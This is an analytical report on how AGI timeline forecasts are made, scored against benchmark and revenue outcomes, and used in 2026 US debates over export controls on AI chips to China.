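In the survey, respondents who gave higher risk estimates tended to give earlier AGI dates, with a correlation of −0.25 between the two. The standard deviation of the risk estimates was 24 percentage points, and the spread of the dates suggests a standard deviation of about four years. Someone whose risk estimate was 24 points higher would therefore tend to give a date roughly one year earlier (0.25 × 4). At that rate, selecting worried people would explain only a small part of the 17-year gap between the safety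 leaders' dates and the LEAP experts' dates. However, the correlation is probably weaker among people who are nearly all worried than in a wider group, so this calculation likely underestimates the effect of selection.

Laboratory staff have better access to the technology than outsiders, but they also have a financial interest in it. The available evidence on their judgement concerns today's tools more than AGI. In an internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026, staff estimated on average that AI made their coding four times as fast. A METR study found a speedup of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, although METR thinks this is too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. The AI Futures Project thinks Anthropic's employees probably overestimate the effect.

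The project's simplest model shows how much this matters for a date. If u is the present speedup, U the speedup that an automated coder would bring, and d the time in which the excess over 1 doubles, then:

time to an automated coder = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates are a doubling time of 5 months and a U of 20. Counting from August 2026, the date depends on the present speedup as follows:

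| Present speedup | Basis | Months to go | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | Low end of METR's range | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 2 times | Kokotajlo's own estimate | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| 4 times | Anthropic staff | 13 | Autumn 2027 |

Someone who takes the staff at their word gets a date two and a half years earlier than someone who uses METR's lowest figure.

Consistent exaggeration would distort the growth rate less than the speedup itself. In Anthropic's surveys, the reported speedup rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. If staff had always reported twice the true excess, the true excess would still have grown twelvefold. But the first figure is a median among staff chosen for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean. A change of respondents or statistic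 could have produced part of the growth, and comparisons of AGI dates can mislead for the same reason. Kokotajlo uses a slower rate than these surveys suggest, partly because other researchers he respects think the growth is slower.

The practitioners are further from the technology. Respondents to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues described a policy community that depends on "industry voices" and cannot independently test what companies claim. One warned that this gap in knowledge can make policymakers "overly reliant on industry claims". If officials take their view of AI from the companies, their forecast dates will tend to follow those of the companies.

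This evidence is indirect. The respondents were describing their profession, not explaining their own forecasts, and many were openly sceptical of industry marketing. Several said that their own dates had moved earlier in recent months, which could be a reaction to better models or to more alarming reading. A short extra question about which AGI forecasts people had read would have helped to tell these apart, by letting the researchers compare the dates of those who had read many with the dates of those who had read none.

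### Whether agreement counts as evidence

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think the match they report between different groups' forecast dates reflects a leap in capability large enough for those groups to notice. That would be a good argument if the groups had reached their dates independently.

Statisticians have a simple formula for how much shared errors reduce the value of agreement. Suppose n groups make forecasts with errors of about the same size, and let ρ be the correlation between any two groups' errors. Their average is then as informative as the average of this many independent groups:

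n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the errors in four groups' forecasts have a correlation of 0.3, the four together provide about as much information as two independent groups. With a correlation of 0.8, they provide as much as 1.2 independent groups, so the last three add almost nothing to the first. Nobody can measure this correlation for AGI dates before AGI arrives, but there are good reasons to think it is high. METR's chart of task lengths informs the AI Futures Project's model, and LEAP's researchers have asked their panelists to forecast it. Metaculus displays the crowd's median beside each question, so forecasters can see it before they answer. More than 93 percent of the practitioners had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some form, so most of them have probably come across the best-known forecasts.

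The same problem can occur within one forecast. The AI Futures Project estimates the arrival of an automated coder in three ways, using the length of tasks AI can do, the speedup in coding and AI companies' revenue. The three methods gave similar dates, which surprised the forecasters and made them somewhat more confident. But each forecaster chose the main numbers for all three methods, and all three use the same model of computing power and research progress. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Lifland had seen the results of the simple speedup model before he set his numbers for it. The agreement between the methods therefore adds some support to the forecast, but less than it would if they were independent.

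Agreement between groups is stronger evidence when they think differently and disagree about other things. The superforecasters and Kokotajlo are nearly two decades apart on human-level AI, so a shared outlook on AGI can't explain why both expect AI to handle long software tasks by about 2028. Both may have relied on the same METR data, but an official still has better grounds for planning around that forecast than around the AGI dates clustered in 2032 and 2033, which come from two groups that are both unusually involved in AI policy and risk.

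## Checking forecasts against what happened

Nobody can yet score a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2032 or 2050, so researchers can instead score the same people's short-term forecasts, such as their predictions of last year's benchmark results, and see what the more accurate forecasters expect in the long run. This assumes that people who forecast well one to three years ahead also forecast well twenty-five years ahead. Careful people are probably careful about both, but there is little evidence for this assumption so far.

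### Scoring rules

The usual rule for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. Write p for the probability a forecaster gave and o for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Over N questions, the score is:

B = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

On the Brier score, a perfect forecaster gets 0, one who is always certain and wrong gets 1, and one who answers 50 percent to everything gets 0.25. For example, in 2022 a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. Their score is (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95. Experts who gave it 8.6 percent get 0.84. If AI had not reached that standard by then, the scores would have been 0.0005 and 0.007.

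The rule rewards honesty. If someone believes the chance is q but reports p, their expected penalty is:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

A forecaster's expected penalty under the Brier score is the squared gap between the probability they report and the one they believe, plus an amount that doesn't depend on what they report. They therefore minimize the penalty by reporting exactly what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70 percent likely but reports 100 percent raises their expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.30.

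Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives 0.146 for the pooled forecasts of superforecasters in tournaments and 0.195 for those of regular forecasters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* gives superforecasters about 0.039 on a set of prediction-market questions. Some questions are much easier than others, so the lower score doesn't mean superforecasters became four times better. Some researchers also add the penalties for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.

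### Forecasts made in 2022

The Olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities that participants had given to four AI results that occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
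| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

These four failures are closer to a single failure, because better language models lie behind all four results. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If the results always went together, the chance would be 2.3 percent, or 1 in 43, which is probably nearer the truth. For the experts, the same assumption gives 8.6 percent, or 1 in 12, so the outcome is surprising but does little to discredit their forecasts.

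The superforecasters were less accurate than the experts on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. The superforecasters seem to have expected less change in general, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

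Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as the bottom 3 percent of participants. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing changes and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat extending the trend. The tournament therefore gives good reason to use a pooled forecast rather than one person's, but little reason to prefer either to extending the trend on questions like these.

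Sarma and colleagues describe an earlier test, run by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters also expected too little progress on benchmarks such as MATH. Superforecasters recruited through the forecasting company Hypermind were furthest off. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were better calibrated. But MATH appears in both studies, so their results partly reflect the same underestimate.

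### Forecasts of 2025

A more enthusiastic group made better forecasts a few years later. Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast the next year of AI progress in a survey by the website AI Digest. Most had come through its newsletter or its posts on X. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters saw a more than 10 percent chance that it would have extremely bad results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

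| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
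| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was close on two of the five benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. The near-perfect median of 40 percent for FrontierMath was partly luck, because it combined forecasts made before and after OpenAI announced its o3 model. That model, announced during the survey, raised the best score from 2 to 24 percent. The median was about 30 percent below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10 percent above it among those who answered afterwards.

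On Cybench, some respondents thought companies would hesitate to publish high scores that might look dangerous. Others felt the tasks were hard and didn't extrapolate the trend.

The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, which grew almost fivefold, while many respondents expected it to double or triple. The survey's starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August, but even tripling the true total at the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, would have given at most $19 billion.

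Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60 percent chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, and OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion. The three forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time, but three questions are far too few to judge anyone by. Many respondents had reasoned that a model was unlikely to devise a new weapons threat. They gave too little weight to the fact that a model could also reach the higher rating by giving useful help to people with only basic training.

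More than a third of respondents also gave ranges that they were 80 percent sure would contain the answer. On the benchmarks, between 70 and 87 percent of the ranges contained it, but on revenue only 58 percent did. These figures are a weaker test of calibration than they look, because everyone forecast the same seven results and one unexpected year for revenue made dozens of ranges wrong at once.

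Epoch AI then compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The later group did slightly better, by a margin that chance could easily produce (p = 0.39), so the accuracy of people's benchmark forecasts didn't show whose timeline deserved more trust. But 90 percent of all respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040, which means about four in five of the later group did too. The comparison therefore can't show whether short timelines are more credible than the 2050 forecast from LEAP's experts.

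### Forecasts for 2026

LEAP's short-range forecasts have mostly been too low. Late in 2025, its median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon afterwards, about five years earlier than predicted, so the Forecasting Research Institute says the 2026 question will resolve at 33 percent or higher.

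Luck could have played a part, since the set has only 15 problems. A model that can solve 14 percent of such problems would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty, and the question counts the best of many models, which makes a lucky score more likely. A reader of the institute's post added that earlier models had together already solved three of the problems, so GPT-5.2 contributed only two new ones. Later results make luck a poor explanation. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panelist who argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, checked his own and other people's forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He puts the best score at 53 percent by the end of 2025.

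The panel's forecast of METR's 80 percent time horizon at the end of 2026 also looks likely to be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the experts' median as 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' as 3.5. On 8 May, with nearly eight months to go, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes, already 91 percent of the experts' median. The forecast is for the longest horizon reached, so the result can't fall. If the horizon doubled every seven months from there, it would reach about 6.7 hours by the end of December. In October, Todd thought his forecast of 6 hours was on track.

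Todd lists other results that came early. He had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts, and it reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. But most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

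He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most and experts somewhat less, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. What the leaders promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months. The summary is useful, and he reports his own misses, but his ranking of the groups depends on which forecasts he chose to include.

LEAP asked when AI systems would outperform superforecasters on ForecastBench, which compares AI forecasts with those that superforecasters made in 2024. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* cautions that many respondents thought an early win would mean little. Many of the questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where access to data matters more than judgement, and because new systems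 are tested every two weeks, one may eventually beat the superforecasters by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Its warning about luck had some support in spring 2026, when four Google DeepMind models stood above the superforecasters on a preliminary ranking in March but only one did in April. By November, however, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported that specialised AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on ForecastBench. If that result lasts, all three groups' median dates were too late.

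The clearest example of forecasters overestimating the pace of progress is *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid AI development. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and they later raised this estimate to about 75 percent. The 65 percent figure depends on how they combined the results. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58 to 66 percent, averaging over individual predictions gave 75 percent, and taking the median of individual predictions gave 84 percent.

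In November 2026 the same group changed its forecasts sharply in response to a new estimate from METR. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this would put the speedup from AI five months ahead of the scenario. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50 percent chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. He and his colleagues now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. METR is unsure of its estimate and would not be surprised by any speedup between 1.3 and 3 times. The group's change of view doesn't yet count as a forecast coming true.

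### AI Impacts' milestones

AI Impacts has collected AI researchers' forecasts for particular tasks since 2016. The forecasts are hard to score, although they ought to be the best long-run test of the researchers' judgement. In the surveys, a task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it in less than a year, "if they chose to". If no laboratory tries, the question stays open, and nobody is responsible for declaring a task done.

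In 2023, respondents gave at least a 50 percent chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment processing site from scratch, write a song indistinguishable from a famous singer's, and fine-tune a language model without help. In January 2026, the head of Anthropic's coding tool said that AI now wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). AI can probably already build the payment site, though the evidence is a company's remark about its own product rather than a test.

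Earlier forecasts from the same project moved in the opposite direction. Grace and colleagues report that 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey had later expected dates in the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Researchers may have been too optimistic in 2016. But AI Impacts also kept asking about tasks that AI could arguably already do. A respondent who didn't know this might answer "five years" in every survey, which would push the expected date back each time.

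The largest miss seems to be in mathematics. According to Todd, the median researcher in December 2024 expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. LEAP's experts were more optimistic in 2025, when the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or help to solve one by 2040, according to Murphy and colleagues. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is on the Millennium list. Mathematicians have not yet validated the proof, and Todd thinks validation could take several years. He had given such a solution a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027, so if the proof holds, his Brier penalty will be 0.86.

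The researchers gave a 50 percent chance of a solution by 2054, which allows for an earlier one, so even a correct proof wouldn't strictly refute their forecast. How bad the forecast was depends on how much probability they gave to a solution in 2026. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds more open problems by October, so such a proof is unlikely to be a lucky exception.

### From benchmarks to usefulness and danger

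Most of these checks concern benchmarks, which measure short, well-defined tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench's tasks give quick feedback and seldom run in parallel, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code. A system could beat the human baseline on RE-Bench without being able to run a research project. The writer Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines expect.

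Users' reports partly support him. When METR (2026) surveyed people who use AI, their median estimate was that it made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Looking back, they put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026. If METR's time horizon doubled every four months, it would have grown eightfold in that year. The results are even patchier outside research and coding. Observer reports that AI browsers from OpenAI and Perplexity struggled to find users, and that OpenAI's checkout service got disappointing results in a trial with Walmart.

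Revenue is the best evidence against Patel's view. By the end of 2025, the three AI companies' annualised revenue was about twice what even a group with very short timelines had expected. Customers would presumably not pay so much more for something that was not becoming more useful. But businesses can spend heavily on tools whose benefits take years to appear, so high revenue is compatible with small effects on GDP so far.

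The gap between benchmarks and usefulness also makes accurate benchmark forecasts weak evidence of when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who expects AGI to take several decades. The two could agree about every benchmark score next year and still disagree about AGI, because Erdil thinks benchmarks measure less of what AGI requires. Data on real-world use would test their disagreement better than another benchmark would.

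The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' short-range accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were not noticeably more worried than the others, though people who underestimated AI benchmarks may also have underestimated the danger. The weapons rating in the AI Digest survey is a better reason for concern, because forecasters underestimated a capability that could contribute directly to a catastrophe. But a higher rating reflects what OpenAI thinks its model could help someone do, and the chance of an attack also depends on who would try and what would stop them.

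The number of independent results is also small. The formula for correlated groups applies to questions too. If forecasters' errors on the AI Digest survey's five benchmarks had a correlation of 0.8, the five would carry about as much information as 1.2 independent questions. A sixth coding or mathematics benchmark would add little information, while questions about hospital use, factory output or actual cyberattacks would add much more.

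The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. If he has, both groups will receive large penalties, 0.98 for the superforecasters and 0.83 for the experts. If he hasn't, the penalties will be 0.0001 and 0.008, and the question will barely distinguish between the groups.

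## How advocates use forecasts to argue for chip controls

By early December 2026, Congress was close to passing three bills that would limit China's access to advanced AI chips and to the machines that make them. Some supporters of such limits base their argument on a forecast, such as that AI will soon outperform almost everyone and whoever has the most chips then will gain a lasting advantage. Others point to smuggling or to how armies already use AI, and much of their argument would hold even if AGI were fifty years away.

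### The rules on selling chips to China

In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. According to Eastland, President Trump has repeatedly supported keeping Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are one generation more advanced, out of China.

Outsiders learned the scale of the approvals on 19 November 2026, when Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the export control law to publish information from the licence applications (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000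 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. But none of these chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

Chinese companies can also rent chips located in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced an interim rule against this on 15 November, effective four days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. The limit is 12 million points of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 scores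 about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. A data centre that already has its chips also needs permission to start renting that much computing power to a Chinese company. Certain shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences.

### The three bills

As introduced, the AI Overwatch Act required the Commerce Department to tell Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences for chip sales, giving Congress time to block them by resolution. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved this version by 42 votes to 2 in January. The revised bill goes further and bans sales of the most advanced chips to China. Lau and colleagues call the ban permanent, while Eastland, writing a few days later, says it would last at least 18 months.

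The Match Act covers chipmaking machines, such as those made by the Dutch company ASML. US officials would first negotiate with allied governments and then apply American controls to foreign companies' sales. An earlier version would have banned these companies from servicing certain machines already in China, but the current version would require them to get US permission instead.

The Chip Security Act is meant to stop buyers from diverting chips after an approved sale, by requiring some way to check where exported chips are.

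None of the three bills was law in early December. Lawmakers plan to attach them to the annual defence package, although the version the House had passed contained no comparable provisions, according to Kasanmascheff. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time on 3 December. Eastland's unnamed sources say his was the last approval the bills needed to go into the package. Congress still has to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century, and the White House usually lobbies for changes at this stage. In 2025, Nvidia led a successful effort, with White House backing, to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act.

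### What the Chip Security Act would require

The order of steps in the Chip Security Act has changed. The version in the Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) set out the main security requirements and gave the Commerce Department a year to study whether to add others. A revised text that Bill Huizenga, the bill's sponsor, offered in June 2026 puts a study first. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) sets these deadlines:

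| Step | Deadline | If the bill becomes law on 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on which checks would work and what they would cost | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed rule | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule requiring a check on exported chips | 1 year | 31 December 2027 |
| First study of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | 31 December 2028 |
| Last date to require mechanisms from that study | 2 years after the study | 31 December 2030 |

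The department would repeat the study of stronger mechanisms every year for three more years, so further requirements could follow as late as the end of 2033. These dates come from the June text. Eastland's sources say the bills changed little in the final negotiations, but the defence package may set different deadlines.

The June text of the bill is broader than the chip-tracking requirement people often describe. An exporter might comply through methods such as regular inspections at the buyer's site, signed statements from a trusted American company that it still controls every chip, or timing a chip's reply to a signal from a known server. The department could require different checks for different regions and companies, depending on the risk of smuggling. The first rule could use only techniques that were feasible on the day the bill became law.

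The text says that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or any location check that needs physical changes to the chip, but it does not clearly forbid them. The later studies must cover ways to prevent tampering and may cover ways to prevent unauthorised use, and the department could then require stronger mechanisms. The department could also waive the requirements if, among other conditions, it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness.

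The cost to the government would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the version the committee approved in March would need ten more full-time staff and cost $12 million by 2031. Nvidia has also begun to introduce location checks itself. On 30 November it said it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software, although an industry group it belongs to had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

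### Smuggling and military use

When the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March, its leaders argued for the bill without giving a date for AGI or a probability of catastrophe. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Mast argues that America can't export advanced chips without confidence that the Chinese military won't get them. He cites repeated espionage, theft and diversion, and says that AI chips already affect the fighting in Iran, Russia and Ukraine. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, adds that the bill would protect American jobs and industry.

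FDD Action, the lobbying arm of the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, makes a similar case. Its *Action Alert* (2026) presents the bill as a way to detect and prevent smuggling. Its later endorsement, published the day before the committee vote, refers to a global AI arms race with the Chinese Communist Party (FDD Action, 2026). The proposed text of the Match Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), opens by stating that AI is already changing military affairs and the balance of power.

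Officials can check most of these claims now. Customs records and prosecutions provide evidence of smuggling, and intelligence agencies can study how China's army uses AI. Huizenga's June text would add evidence by requiring the Defense Department to report every year on how China's missile force uses AI and American chip technology. A new survey that moved the median date for AGI from 2032 to 2050 would barely affect this argument, because an army can use smuggled chips long before AGI exists.

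It is harder to tell whether Mast's talk of a "race" relies on a forecast. He says that the bill "is about winning the AI Arms Race" and mentions whose AI can improve faster. If he means that each side wants better weapons and intelligence every year, he needs no forecast. If he means that the first country to reach some level of AI will gain a decisive lead, his argument depends on when a country will reach that level and how long its lead would last. He doesn't say which he means, but his examples concern current wars and decisions about nuclear weapons, which suggests the first.

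"Super intelligence" is even easier to misread. In its announcement of the rental rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security uses "advanced super intelligence (SI) chips and servers" to mean hardware that companies can already buy. The Bureau's stated reason for the rule is that cloud computing lets companies use chips they couldn't legally import. Someone who set the phrase beside the practitioners' median date of 2038 for superintelligence could easily give the impression that the government wrote the rule because it expected such AI soon.

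The bills progressed rapidly in November after a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Forecasts had little to do with this progress either. Lau and colleagues say the scandal led both parties to push harder for stricter controls.

### A date as the main premise

In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, based his case for export controls on a forecast that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He wrote that such AI would need millions of chips. American companies would have enough by then, he argued, but whether China did would depend mainly on export controls. The controls would therefore largely determine whether both sides had such AI or only the United States and its allies. If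 only one side had it, that side might use it to build even better AI and turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

The date matters to this argument because China is developing its own chip industry, so a ban on sales might leave it short of chips in 2027 but not in 2045. Amodei's forecast was one person's judgement, and he gave no percentiles. Someone could call 2026 and 2027 the "most likely" years but still think a later date more probable, if they gave those two years a combined chance of 40 percent and spread the other 60 percent thinly over the next few decades. The essay describes what would happen in 2026 and 2027 but gives no comparable account of what the controls would achieve if such AI came much later.

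Anthropic went further in March 2025, when it advised the White House on its plan for AI. The company asked for stricter export controls, among other measures, and said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. It attributed this forecast to Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. But that essay said only that such AI *could* come as early as 2026 and might take much longer, a caveat Anthropic left out. Amodei may have become more confident, since his January essay gave similar years, but then Anthropic should have cited that essay and kept its qualifier, "most likely".

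Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these controls, because they would leave its Chinese competitors with fewer chips. That doesn't make the forecast wrong, but it is a reason to test the same argument with dates from people who have nothing to gain, such as the superforecasters. Their median date for AGI, under a different and demanding definition, is 2047 if it arrives this century.

### Risk estimates as a reason to act

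In 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI published a plan, commissioned by the US State Department, for making advanced AI safer. Gladstone spoke to more than 200 people in government, research and AI companies. It also privately asked some staff of leading AI laboratories how likely it was that AI would cause an incident with "global and irreversible effects" during 2024, and their answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent. The plan recommended tighter controls on AI chips and legal limits on the computing power that companies could use to train AI.

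These estimates are much higher than those in the surveys of researchers and forecasters. A constant annual chance of 4 percent would amount to 34 percent over ten years, and 20 percent would amount to 89 percent. The laboratory staff may have known something alarming, but they may also have been the people most willing to share their fears with someone writing a safety plan. "Global and irreversible effects" is also vague, so one person might have been thinking of human extinction and another of lasting damage to the world's financial system.

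Gladstone AI was right to warn that the figures were informal and probably biased. Repeating "4 to 20 percent" without that warning makes a few private conversations sound like a survey, and attaching the State Department's name can make them sound like an official assessment, which they weren't. No such incident happened in 2024, but that is only weak evidence against the estimates, because even the highest, 20 percent, implied an 80 percent chance that the year would pass without one.

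The plan also argued that people could turn AI into a weapon and that developers could lose control of it, so its case for controls did not depend entirely on these numbers. The estimates mainly gave readers a reason to act quickly. They couldn't show how much the danger would fall under tighter chip controls, because nobody had asked the laboratory staff for a second estimate that assumed such controls.

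Some proposals depend more on how dangerous superintelligence would be if built than on when it will arrive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, proposed an international agreement in November 2025 that would limit the scale of AI training and track AI chips to enforce the limit. The proposal's central premise is that building superintelligence too early could kill everyone. Someone who accepts this could support the agreement whether they expected superintelligence in 2030 or 2060, though the date would affect how soon governments had to sign it. The agreement would restrict American companies as well as Chinese ones, so evidence that China is smuggling chips would do little to support it. The Chip Security Act, by contrast, would not apply to chips in the United States.

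Advocates could also cite the survey of national security practitioners as evidence of urgency. But IST published no results on chip controls, and the Future of Life Institute's support for the survey doesn't show that anyone has used it to argue for such controls.

Forecasts can also support arguments about a bill's details. Rehman's complaint about the Chip Security Act's deadlines is a reason to shorten them, and would apply to almost any measure that took as long to implement.

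## Whether a forecast supports a chip control

*US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), treats timelines and predictions as central to the dispute over chip exports. A forecast that advanced AI may come by 2032 needs several other premises to support restricting chips now, and a timeline survey bears on only some of those premises.

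| Premise | Evidence that would support it | What a timeline survey adds |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power largely decides who builds advanced AI first | How AI improves with more computing power, and how far better algorithms or copying can replace it | Nothing |
| The control slows the rival | What the rival could buy, rent, smuggle or make with the control and without it | Nothing, unless it asks for the rival's date in both cases |
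| The control takes effect in time | Legal deadlines and the time needed to enforce them | The chance that AGI comes before the control binds |
| The control lasts long enough | Growth of the rival's own chip industry | The chance that AGI comes before the control wears off |
| The costs are worth bearing | Lost sales, retaliation, lost cooperation | Little, since an early date can raise both the benefits and the costs |

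Most surveys also ask when AGI will first exist anywhere. Chip controls on China are meant to delay when a Chinese developer builds AGI, and a median forecast of 2032 for the first AGI does not measure how far behind China would be.

### When a slow rule would matter

Suppose a hypothetical chip rule starts to bind at the end of 2029 and loses its effect at the end of 2036, perhaps because China can by then make enough chips of its own. Fitting the two-piece normal curve to someone's P10, P50 and P90 gives the probability they assign to AGI arriving between those dates, F(2036) − F(2029). For a person who answers 2028, 2032 and 2045, that is 65 percent minus 17 percent, or 48 percent.

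| Invented forecast (P10, P50, P90) | AGI before the rule binds | AGI while it works | AGI after it wears off | While it works, if it binds two years earlier | While it works, if it lasts four years longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027, 2028, 2031 | 67% | 33% | under 0.1% | 90% | 33% |
| 2028, 2032, 2045 | 17% | 48% | 35% | 60% | 62% |
| 2035, 2050, 2090 | 4% | 8% | 88% | 9% | 16% |

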